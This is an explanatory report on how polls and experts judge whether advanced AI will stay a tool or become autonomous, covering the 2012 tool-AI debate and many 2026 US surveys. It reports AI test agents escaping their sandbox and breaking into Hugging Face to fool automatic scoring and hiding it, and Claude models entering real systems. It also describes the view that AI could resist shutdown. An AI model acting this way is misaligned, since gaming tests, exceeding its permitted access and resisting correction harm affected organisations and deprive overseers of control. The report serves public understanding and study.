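# Will advanced AI stay a tool or become autonomous? What the public and experts think

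## The question and how opinion on it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, finding a fault in a program or planning a journey. People disagree about whether humans will keep control of AI, meaning the ability to direct, correct and stop it, as it gets more capable. Some expect advanced AI to remain a tool, while others expect it to act on aims that nobody gave it. Researchers have put the question to the general public, to AI specialists and to small groups of citizens who studied the subject first. The answers depend a good deal on who asks, whom they ask and how they word the question.

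The tool view is the belief that future AI will have no goals of its own and that people will be able to direct it and switch it off. A navigation app, for example, works out a better route than most drivers could, but the driver decides whether to follow it.

The agent view is the belief that sufficiently advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, possibly against human wishes. People who hold this view expect that a capable enough AI could resist correction, because a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goals. An employee might similarly hide a bad month from a boss who wants higher sales, in order to keep their job.

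Companies sell "AI agents", a term that causes confusion. It means only that a system carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, so someone who lets an AI agent book a holiday can still consistently see AI as a tool.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A prediction that AI will stay under human control is a forecast that events may one day prove right or wrong. Someone who says it should stay under human control is making a value judgement, and has not said whether they expect it to.

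How worried someone is depends on both of these and on much else. A person may expect AI to remain obedient and still worry about it, since it would also obey fraudsters and dictators. Another may expect AI to escape human control in two hundred years and not be worried.

Whether ordinary people can influence the outcome depends more on politics and companies than on the technology. Someone who thinks a handful of firms will decide everything may be worried and want strict control, yet see no point in saying so.

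The forecast that AI will stay a tool combines two beliefs, that AI will have no goals of its own and that we will be able to switch it off. These usually go together, but either can be true without the other. A guard dog has its own goals but can be chained up by its owner, while a power grid has no goals but no government could switch it off for a month. A poll question that covers only one of these beliefs therefore measures only half of the tool view.

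### The 2012 dispute over "tool AI"

The contrast between tools and agents became a regular subject of debate among specialists through a dispute about a charity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend donations to the institute. The institute wanted to ensure that the first machines far smarter than people would have goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a safer kind of machine, one that works as a tool rather than an agent.

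In his account, both kinds first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays that action and the reasons for it, while an agent carries it out. He argued that a tool should be the "default picture" of a future general AI, because programmers can nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and because most software already worked the way Google Maps does.

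People had argued to Karnofsky that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone that reckless would not take the time to apply the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures against such people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied within months in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His main argument is that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. A machine that gives superhuman advice needs a model of the world, a grasp of what the user wants, and ways to search for plans and explain them. Each of these can go wrong in ways that only specialists in AI safety would notice. If the machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, no human can check the claim by reading the sequence, so the person who approves the suggestion is taking it on trust.

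Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally gives advice rather than acting on its own. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because asking a human would not be worth the effort.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that even if tools are safer, people will not stay content with them. Map users, for example, want to reach their destination rather than just get directions. The essay also argues that if a human check takes up half the time of each decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process, so a competitor who drops the check wins.

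Branwen also argued that a system that can act should be more intelligent, because it can choose which data to gather and how long to think, and so learns better. It should never do worse than a tool, since it can always limit itself to giving advice. Branwen conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change.

Karnofsky seemed right for a while, because the chatbots that made AI familiar to the public mostly answered questions and left the acting to people. The spread of AI agents since then fits Branwen's view better. But the economic argument is only a reason to expect systems that act without asking. It doesn't settle whether such systems will come to have goals of their own, so a respondent can know that AI now books flights and writes programs unaided without holding the agent view.

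Both views have outlasted the original debate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the beliefs of 111 AI experts formed two opposing clusters that matched these views. A more recent position, "AI as normal technology", is similar to the tool view.

### What the public had heard by autumn 2026

Several polls date from the autumn of 2026, when AI agents were already ordinary products. For example, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, offers a programming assistant with an "auto mode", in which the assistant acts on its own while a filter blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

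In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking skill when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 but could not yet tell which AI was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and admitted it publicly the next day. The admission led to headlines such as *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026).

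In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended and pointed out that the models had run without the safeguards of its public products.

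The incident can be read as support for the agent view, because the agents coordinated and hid what they had done, or for the tool view, because they did it all for a score on the test that OpenAI had set them.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. On September 9, it added a fourth case, from January. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

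Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the intrusions mainly to operational failure, in which models mistook real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models discounted good evidence that the targets were real and recklessly continued, though it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. This evidence is hard to use to decide between the two views, because the models did harm that nobody had asked for while carrying out the task they were given.

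Three days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, quickly agreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the researcher Jacob Coxon had just left the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. By that evening, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

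A poll from late September surveyed people who had just heard AI developers describe AI as dangerous, so every percentage from that season should be reported with its fieldwork dates.

### Who answers a survey

The best guide to the pitfalls of measuring opinion on AI is *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It covers research on public attitudes, mainly from North America and Europe, and draws on a database of English-language survey questions from 2014 to 2023.

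In a probability sample every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random. From such a sample a pollster can estimate what share of a country holds a view and how far chance may have shifted the figure, but no sampling method can rescue a bad question. With 1,000 respondents and an evenly split answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

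1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250 people it is about 6 points, so a five-point gap between two age groups of that size may well be noise.

An opt-in panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards. Pollsters set quotas or weight the answers so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Panels are cheap and quick, and they work well for comparing groups within the same survey, but people who join them may think differently from people who don't.

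Opt-in surveys also attract careless answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite work by the Pew Research Center in which 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus replies, which tended to be positive. A finding that 5% of an opt-in sample would welcome rule by machines is therefore almost no evidence of real support.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Field, for example, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about 10%. A sample with a low response rate may be skewed, but the rate alone is not enough to determine whether it is or in which direction.

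Self-selection skews a survey's results when the people who choose to answer differ from the rest on the matter under study. A survey on AI catastrophe presumably appeals most to people who already have a view on the subject. Researchers can detect some of this by comparing respondents with everyone they invited on age or job title, but they cannot compare opinions this way, because they do not know what the non-respondents think.

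The samples in the database are generally poor. Of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. But the database ends in 2023, and 92% of its public opinion surveys came from academic publications, so it provides little evidence about the commercial polls of 2026.

### What the questions capture

On an agree-disagree scale, respondents rate a statement, such as "People will always be able to switch AI off", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers can compare groups and years using identical wording, but the ratings don't show why people agreed. Some respondents also agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them.

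The middle of the scale is especially hard to interpret because both undecided people and people who have never thought about the matter choose it. A "don't know" option would separate them, but Dreksler and colleagues found one in only 11% of survey questions. Without that option, people make up answers. When the polling company Ipsos asked about an invented politician in a 2022 survey, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about this person. Many respondents' views on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, are surely no firmer.

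An open question lets people answer in their own words, which shows what comes to mind unprompted. But people may not mention every concern they have, so someone who writes about jobs may also fear loss of control. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories, and their choice of categories affects the results.

In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, or to different texts before the same question. Any difference between the groups' answers, beyond chance, then comes from the version or text they saw. The method cannot show which version reveals the "real" opinion, or whether the effect would last a week.

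Such experiments matter here because respondents may understand "AI" differently. One may picture a chatbot, another a self-driving car, and another a robot from a film, yet all three answer the same question about whether "AI" will stay under control. Dreksler and colleagues found that most questions in the database still ask about AI in general.

Question order also affects answers. Questions about crime can affect how people answer the next one about safety, and people who take a position early in a survey feel some pressure to stick to it. Pollsters sometimes also read out arguments or a definition first, and later reports quote the percentage without mentioning them.

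In the database, 88% of questions dealt with beliefs and judgements, 7% with behaviour and 4% with emotions. Research up to 2023 therefore revealed more about people's opinions of risk than about their fear, and it could seldom link either to how they voted or what they bought. Support for a technology does not predict its use very well either. Dreksler and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to use various autonomous systems themselves than to support them as policy.

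A headline can also mislead with correct numbers if it leaves out the largest group. In one Office for National Statistics survey of British adults, 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. A headline based on only the last two figures could correctly say that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but readers wouldn't learn that the most common view was neither.

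### Opinion after discussion

All the methods so far record what people think on the spot, often about something they have barely considered. Deliberative methods instead give selected members of the public balanced information and let them question experts and discuss the matter before they give their views.

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people before and after they read briefing papers, hear from experts and discuss the subject. If a control group answers the same questions without attending, organisers can attribute a shift in opinion to the event as a whole, but rarely to the papers, experts or discussion separately. The result estimates what the public would think if it had studied the subject. It doesn't measure current public opinion, because the rest of the country did not attend.

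A citizens' assembly usually has fewer participants and runs longer. The organisers select members at random to resemble the population, and the members meet over several sessions to write joint recommendations. An assembly can show what a cross-section of people can agree on and why, but it is too small to provide reliable national percentages. For example, Belgium convened a panel of 60 people on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

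Both formats depend on how fair the briefing is and who takes part. OpenAI funded a series of experiments in democratic input to AI, and the organisers reported that some groups were less representative than they wanted because of self-selection and because people with little internet access were hard to reach.

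## What opinion polls find about human control of AI

In the autumn of 2026, several American pollsters asked about AI within a few weeks of each other. Their questions covered what people think will happen (expectation questions), how much something worries them (concern questions), and what they want (preference questions).

The tool view and the agent view are expectations about what AI will become, but most poll questions about AI are about people's concerns or preferences. The polls also surveyed only Americans, so they don't show whether people elsewhere think the same.

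### What people want

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. NORC recruits its panel by probability sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right.

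In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

The 8 in 10 Americans in this result may or may not fear that AI will escape. An engineer who is sure that people will always be able to switch AI off might want the government to keep it that way. Her neighbour might think AI will probably slip out of control in his lifetime and want the government to try to prevent it. Both would answer "extremely important", so the result would be the same whether all of the 8 in 10 thought like the engineer or like the neighbour. Most people would presumably also call safe drinking water very important, though few of them expect to be poisoned.

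The figure still shows that human control is one of Americans' top priorities for AI policy. About as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, but only about half wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation, and slightly fewer wanted it to prioritize competing with China.

The 64% who think AI is progressing too fast are also judging rather than forecasting, and their reasons vary. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, expected AI to keep progressing fast "on its own" but said the speed didn't bother her.

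The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) is that Americans agree more on slowing AI down than on stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) gave people four options for what US companies should do. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated.

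Other polls found far more support for a halt. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico on September 13–15, starting the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% thought that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven.

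Support for a halt ranges from 30% to nearly two-thirds, probably in part because the polls offered different answers. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose slower development, whereas Politico's apparently had to choose between pausing and continuing, or give no opinion. The Future of Life Institute also found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third of its respondents must have supported both that and a pause, since the two shares add up to well over 100%. Many people seem to want restraint without having settled on what kind.

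More people support safety rules for AI than a halt to its development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed.

### What worries people

Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In response, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the 73% in the headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Because the question included the word "potentially", someone who considers the threat remote can still say they are somewhat concerned, so the 38% is a better guide to how many people are seriously worried.

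Another question more closely reflects the difference between the tool and agent views. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

The 52% may not all hold the tool view, since people who expect AI to escape human control one day may still worry more about misuse in the meantime. The 33% may not all hold the agent view either, because an autonomous agent can do damage without having goals of its own.

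The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reported that voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

But a worry can come second in a forced choice and still be widespread. When CBS News asked about this danger separately, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

People may also worry less about human control of AI than about its effects on users. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, found in June 2025 that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. When Pew asked the 57% to give their main reason in their own words, the most common answer was that AI would erode human abilities. Someone with that fear could still believe that AI will stay a tool, since people can lose skills by relying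 on a machine that always obeys them.

Warnings from AI companies may have added to the concern in September, but some people doubted that they were sincere. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

### What people expect

Few pollsters ask directly whether humans will lose control of AI. Yahoo and YouGov did in late October 2025, and 63% of Americans considered it at least somewhat likely that AI will one day become so intelligent that "humans won't be able to control it anymore", according to the technology site Android Central.

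This is the best evidence that most Americans reject at least half of the tool view, the belief that people will be able to direct AI and switch it off. It doesn't show that they accept the agent view, because the question doesn't mention goals. Some respondents may have imagined a rebellious machine and others a system too complicated for anyone to manage. The question also gives no date, and "somewhat likely" can mean different probabilities to different people.

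The other answers in that survey make it hard to divide the public into optimists and pessimists. 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. As the same people answered both questions, at least

63% + 60% − 100% = 23%

must expect both. 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 10% expect AI to escape control without expecting it to destroy us.

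A similar calculation shows how people could want one outcome and expect another. If 63% of the people in AP-NORC's poll had also expected a loss of control, at least 43% of respondents would both want the government to keep AI under control and expect AI to become uncontrollable. The two polls took place eleven months apart with different samples, so the 43% is only an illustration, but it shows that what people want can be a very poor guide to what they expect.

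Estimates of how many Americans expect a catastrophe vary widely. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% considered it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Yahoo and YouGov's figure was about twice as high, at 53%. The difference between registered voters and all adults is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The wording may matter more, since a civilisation can be destroyed while some people survive.

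Politico's results depend even more on which answers are grouped together. In its poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. The headline figure of roughly two-thirds combines all three groups, but only the first clearly predicted that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who calls the risk moderate may be thinking of a 5% chance, which is enough to worry about for a disaster of this size.

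Some polls ask about the development of highly capable AI, a step on the way to losing control. The Future of Life Institute found that most Americans expect companies to develop superhuman AI. Public First (2025) found that just over 21% expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, before the end of the decade. In an older Morning Consult poll, about 7 in 10 adults thought that the AI tools of the time could lead to AGI. These results don't show that belief in AGI has collapsed, because Morning Consult asked whether AGI was possible and Public First asked when it would happen.

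In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed in July 2026 that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes. But 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable unintended outcomes, and 65.9% that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits. Expecting unintended harm doesn't show that people see AI as an agent, since medicines and motorways also cause such harm.

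Many Americans doubt that the government or companies will control AI well. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. In a CBS News poll in May 2026, majorities in every age group and at every level of education did not believe that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

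By September, 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people may therefore expect AI to get out of control because they distrust the people in charge of it, even if they have no view about what goals AI will have.

### Control over AI in one's own life

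When ordinary people talk about controlling AI, they may be thinking about how it affects their own lives rather than about a machine that resists shutdown. For example, if a program rejects a job applicant's CV, the applicant has lost some control over AI, even though the employer can turn the program off at any time.

The Pew Research Center (2025) asked about this kind of control in the same June survey of 5,023 adults. A majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, though a majority was also open to letting AI help with everyday tasks. Most opposed a role for AI in personal matters such as religion and matchmaking, but people were more open to its use in forecasting the weather and developing medicines.

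These answers fit Karnofsky's 2012 distinction between software that shows its user the best action and software that carries it out. People will take a machine's advice, but many want a person to make the decision. Even if AI were more accurate at reading medical scans, 81% would want both AI and a human to read theirs, 14% only a human and 3% only AI, according to a March 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

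More use of AI has not removed this reluctance. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults that Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor ran between July 5 and August 1, 2026. In the survey, 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people resisted letting AI make decisions about them. The researchers used quotas and weights rather than a probability sample, and people who take online surveys for a market research company probably use more AI than average. The increase since 2024 is therefore more reliable than the 72% figure, as long as the researchers recruited people in the same way each time.

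Branwen's argument that people will not stay content with tools concerns their behavior, not the opinions they give in polls. A patient who wants a doctor to check every scan may change their mind if that means waiting three weeks instead of ten minutes. None of these polls included the drawbacks of human involvement, such as longer waits, so they probably overstate how firmly people would insist on it.

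### How opinion has changed

Polls can show a trend only if they repeat the same question. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents held that view in February 2026. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said AI was moving too fast. However, 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three main answers add up to 99%. Among Pew's respondents who had an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls therefore don't establish whether opinion stayed stable or the share fell by about ten points.

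Two YouGov polls showed an even quicker apparent change. On May 9–11, 2026, 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, including 69% of Independents (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar but not identical question, and only 59% of Independents said too quickly, according to a further report (YouGov, 2026). Another 19% of Independents thought the pace was about right, and roughly a fifth gave some other answer, most likely that they weren't sure. The change in the question is a more plausible explanation for the drop than a tenth of Independents changing their minds in three weeks.

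Some pollsters have repeated questions in the same words. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported the results for spring and summer 2025. Quinnipiac has asked since April 2025 whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives, starting with Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). The University of Pennsylvania asked largely the same people twice in 2026 about AI's impact on the country, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both sets of answers.

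| Repeated question | Type | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race (YouGov) | Concern | 36% (Nov–Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | Expectation | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025) | 47% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Expectation | 44% (Apr 2025) | 53% (Sept 2026) |
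| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Expectation | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

Opinion clearly darkened during 2025. The rise in concern about extinction is the least certain part. YouGov's June survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the one in March was similar, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

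so a rise of 6 points is only just larger than chance would explain. The 13-point rise in the share who expected AI to harm society is far beyond that.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 result was "little changed" from March, so most of the 9-point increase came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before AI executives called for a slowdown. Those events dominated the news but didn't noticeably change how many Americans expected AI to harm their own daily lives. They may still have changed expectations about human control of AI, which Quinnipiac's question didn't cover.

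The small fall in pessimism between the Annenberg surveys is well within the margin of error. The second survey ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so it can't show the effect of that news.

Other repeated surveys are less consistent. Gallup (2026), which polls with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the share of voters worried by AI fell over three years but remained around four in ten. Several polls therefore show rising pessimism, but it did not begin with the arrival of chatbots, and not every measure of worry has risen.

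### Differences by party, age and use of AI

Democrats are more critical of AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters were also more likely to support pausing AI development, by 58% to 44%.

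The same pattern was sharper in the Annenberg survey of June and July, in which 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a difference small enough to be chance. But 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, against 58% of Republicans. The parties seem to disagree less about what AI will do than about what the government should do about it.

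Americans' concern about AI may differ by party more than their expectations do. In a YouGov poll on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). President Trump had been dismissing such fears that month. Without answers to the same question from before September, we cannot tell whether Republicans were following him or already held this view.

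Polls conflict on how concern about AI's speed varies with age. Ortutay and Sanders reported more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. Among registered voters, Fox News found that people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI is moving too fast. The difference might be because Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development. A retired person may object to chatbots at the bank without having an opinion on AI research.

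Young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about AI's overall impact. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact over ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was even wider in the spring. Each group had fewer than 300 respondents, but a 17-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

People who use AI most are the most positive about it. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Age doesn't explain this, because people over 65 used AI least and were still the least negative. Using AI may make people more relaxed about it, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. We can't tell which from a survey that measures use and opinion at the same time.

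People who use AI every day have a better opinion of the technology as a whole, but they were about as likely as non-users to expect it to be bad for jobs (57%) and privacy (69%).

Knowing about AI, or at least feeling that one does, may affect people's views differently from using it. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it could end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. If the fear came mainly from ignorance, one would expect the opposite. But people are poor judges of their own expertise. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that using AI seems to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

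### Is the concern shallow?

A sceptic might object that people worry about AI only because a pollster has just brought it up. If a stranger asks whether AI could threaten human survival, "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer because it doesn't commit the respondent to anything.

The Argument's survey provides the best support for this objection. In it, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but just 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

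AI also ranked low against other dangers when the public was first hearing much about it. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults for the most likely cause of human extinction, and nuclear war came first with 42%. People who rate AI as a threat when they consider it alone may therefore rank it lower when they compare it with other dangers.

For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling firm Civiqs asked people to explain in their own words why they considered AI unsafe. The main reasons were that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not subject to enough control and regulation. People did raise control without prompting, but those who mentioned it alongside regulation probably meant that the authorities are not controlling AI companies, rather than that the companies are losing control of their AI.

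There is also good evidence against the objection that people make up their opinions on the spot. The Annenberg researchers calculated the correlation between the same people's answers in the spring and summer of 2026. A correlation is 1 if the answers keep exactly the same pattern and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the US and 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is a fact about their own lives. The first figure would have been close to zero if people had been making up their opinions.

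Two things weaken this evidence. The calculation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took part both times, apparently because it leaves out those who answered "not sure", whose views are presumably the least settled. It also concerns AI's impact in general, and people can have a firm opinion on whether AI is good for the country but only a vague one on whether it will obey them.

A low ranking doesn't prove that a belief is insincere either. Voters may rank issues by what affects them now or by what a politician could fix. Theusch, the truck driver, brought up the film "Terminator" and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Someone who feels that powerless has little reason to make AI a voting issue.

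Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. The one large change in Annenberg's surveys fits this account. It concerned data centers, which people can see and local councils can reject. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

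The Argument's survey predates the July break-in and the September calls for a slowdown, so the 6% figure for AI may have risen since. But the gap between 27% and 6% is so wide that prompted concern is a poor guide to how people will vote. Most people seldom think about AI, and prompted concern is better evidence of what they believe when they do.

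## The words people use for AI, and how wording changes their answers

In a poll, the pollster writes the questions and the answers people choose from. Two American studies instead let people describe AI in their own words. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether the words people read about AI change what they think of it.

### What people say AI is like

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers had people complete the sentence "AI is like" and told them there were no wrong answers. The results cover twelve of the sixteen months because of technical problems.

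The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers call the samples nationally representative because each month's sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age to within half a percentage point. But Prolific is an opt-in panel, so these were not probability samples. The team disabled pasting and threw out 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors.

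To group the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers discussed these groups and merged them into 20, for example by combining "stringing together ideas" with a chef who combines ingredients. They then added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was close enough, leaving about a tenth ungrouped.

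The two most common images, at about 10% each, were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and a brain that can reason. Search engines made up 9%, assistants and robots 8% each, and computers 7%.

Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together account for 32% of all metaphors in the published counts. Beings that could in principle want something, from assistants, robots and teachers to pets, genies and gods, account for 33%. The brain is hard to classify. One respondent called AI an external brain that helps you solve problems, which sounds more like a tool than a being with its own goals.

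Most of these beings serve somebody, as an assistant or a fairy godmother does, so the 33% is not the share of Americans who hold the agent view. Openly threatening images were rare. 57 people, or 0.5%, described AI as a thief, and 2% compared it to a lifeform such as a plant or an ecosystem, which the researchers describe as potentially growing beyond human control. A few respondents mentioned the Terminator, and one compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

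The question was also about how AI works, which leads people to think of the software they know today. Someone who expects machines to take over in 2050 could still write that AI is like a calculator. The metaphors are therefore good evidence of how people picture current AI, but weak evidence of what they expect from future AI.

### Scoring human-likeness

Cheng and colleagues also scored how human-like each metaphor was. They used a language model that fills in missing words, and compared the probability of a human pronoun in place of "AI" with the probability of "it":

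score = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

A metaphor with a score above zero counts as human-like. For example, "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is a far more likely sentence than "It is a teacher".

This method is consistent and works on thousands of answers, but it measures how English speakers use pronouns. People who call AI a teacher get the same score whether they mean that it explains fractions well or that it has opinions about its pupils. The team's automatic score for warmth looks even less reliable, since the published examples of warm metaphors include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief".

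Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. The 34% is a relative change, like a rise from 30% of metaphors to 40%. Metaphors comparing AI to teachers, friends, assistants, children, robots and gods became more common, while those comparing it to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers became less common. The tool metaphor showed no statistically significant trend.

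The images that became more common were mostly friendly and helpful, so they don't clearly show that the public is moving from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as an agent. During those months, companies also released several chatbots that talk like people, and respondents may have been describing those products.

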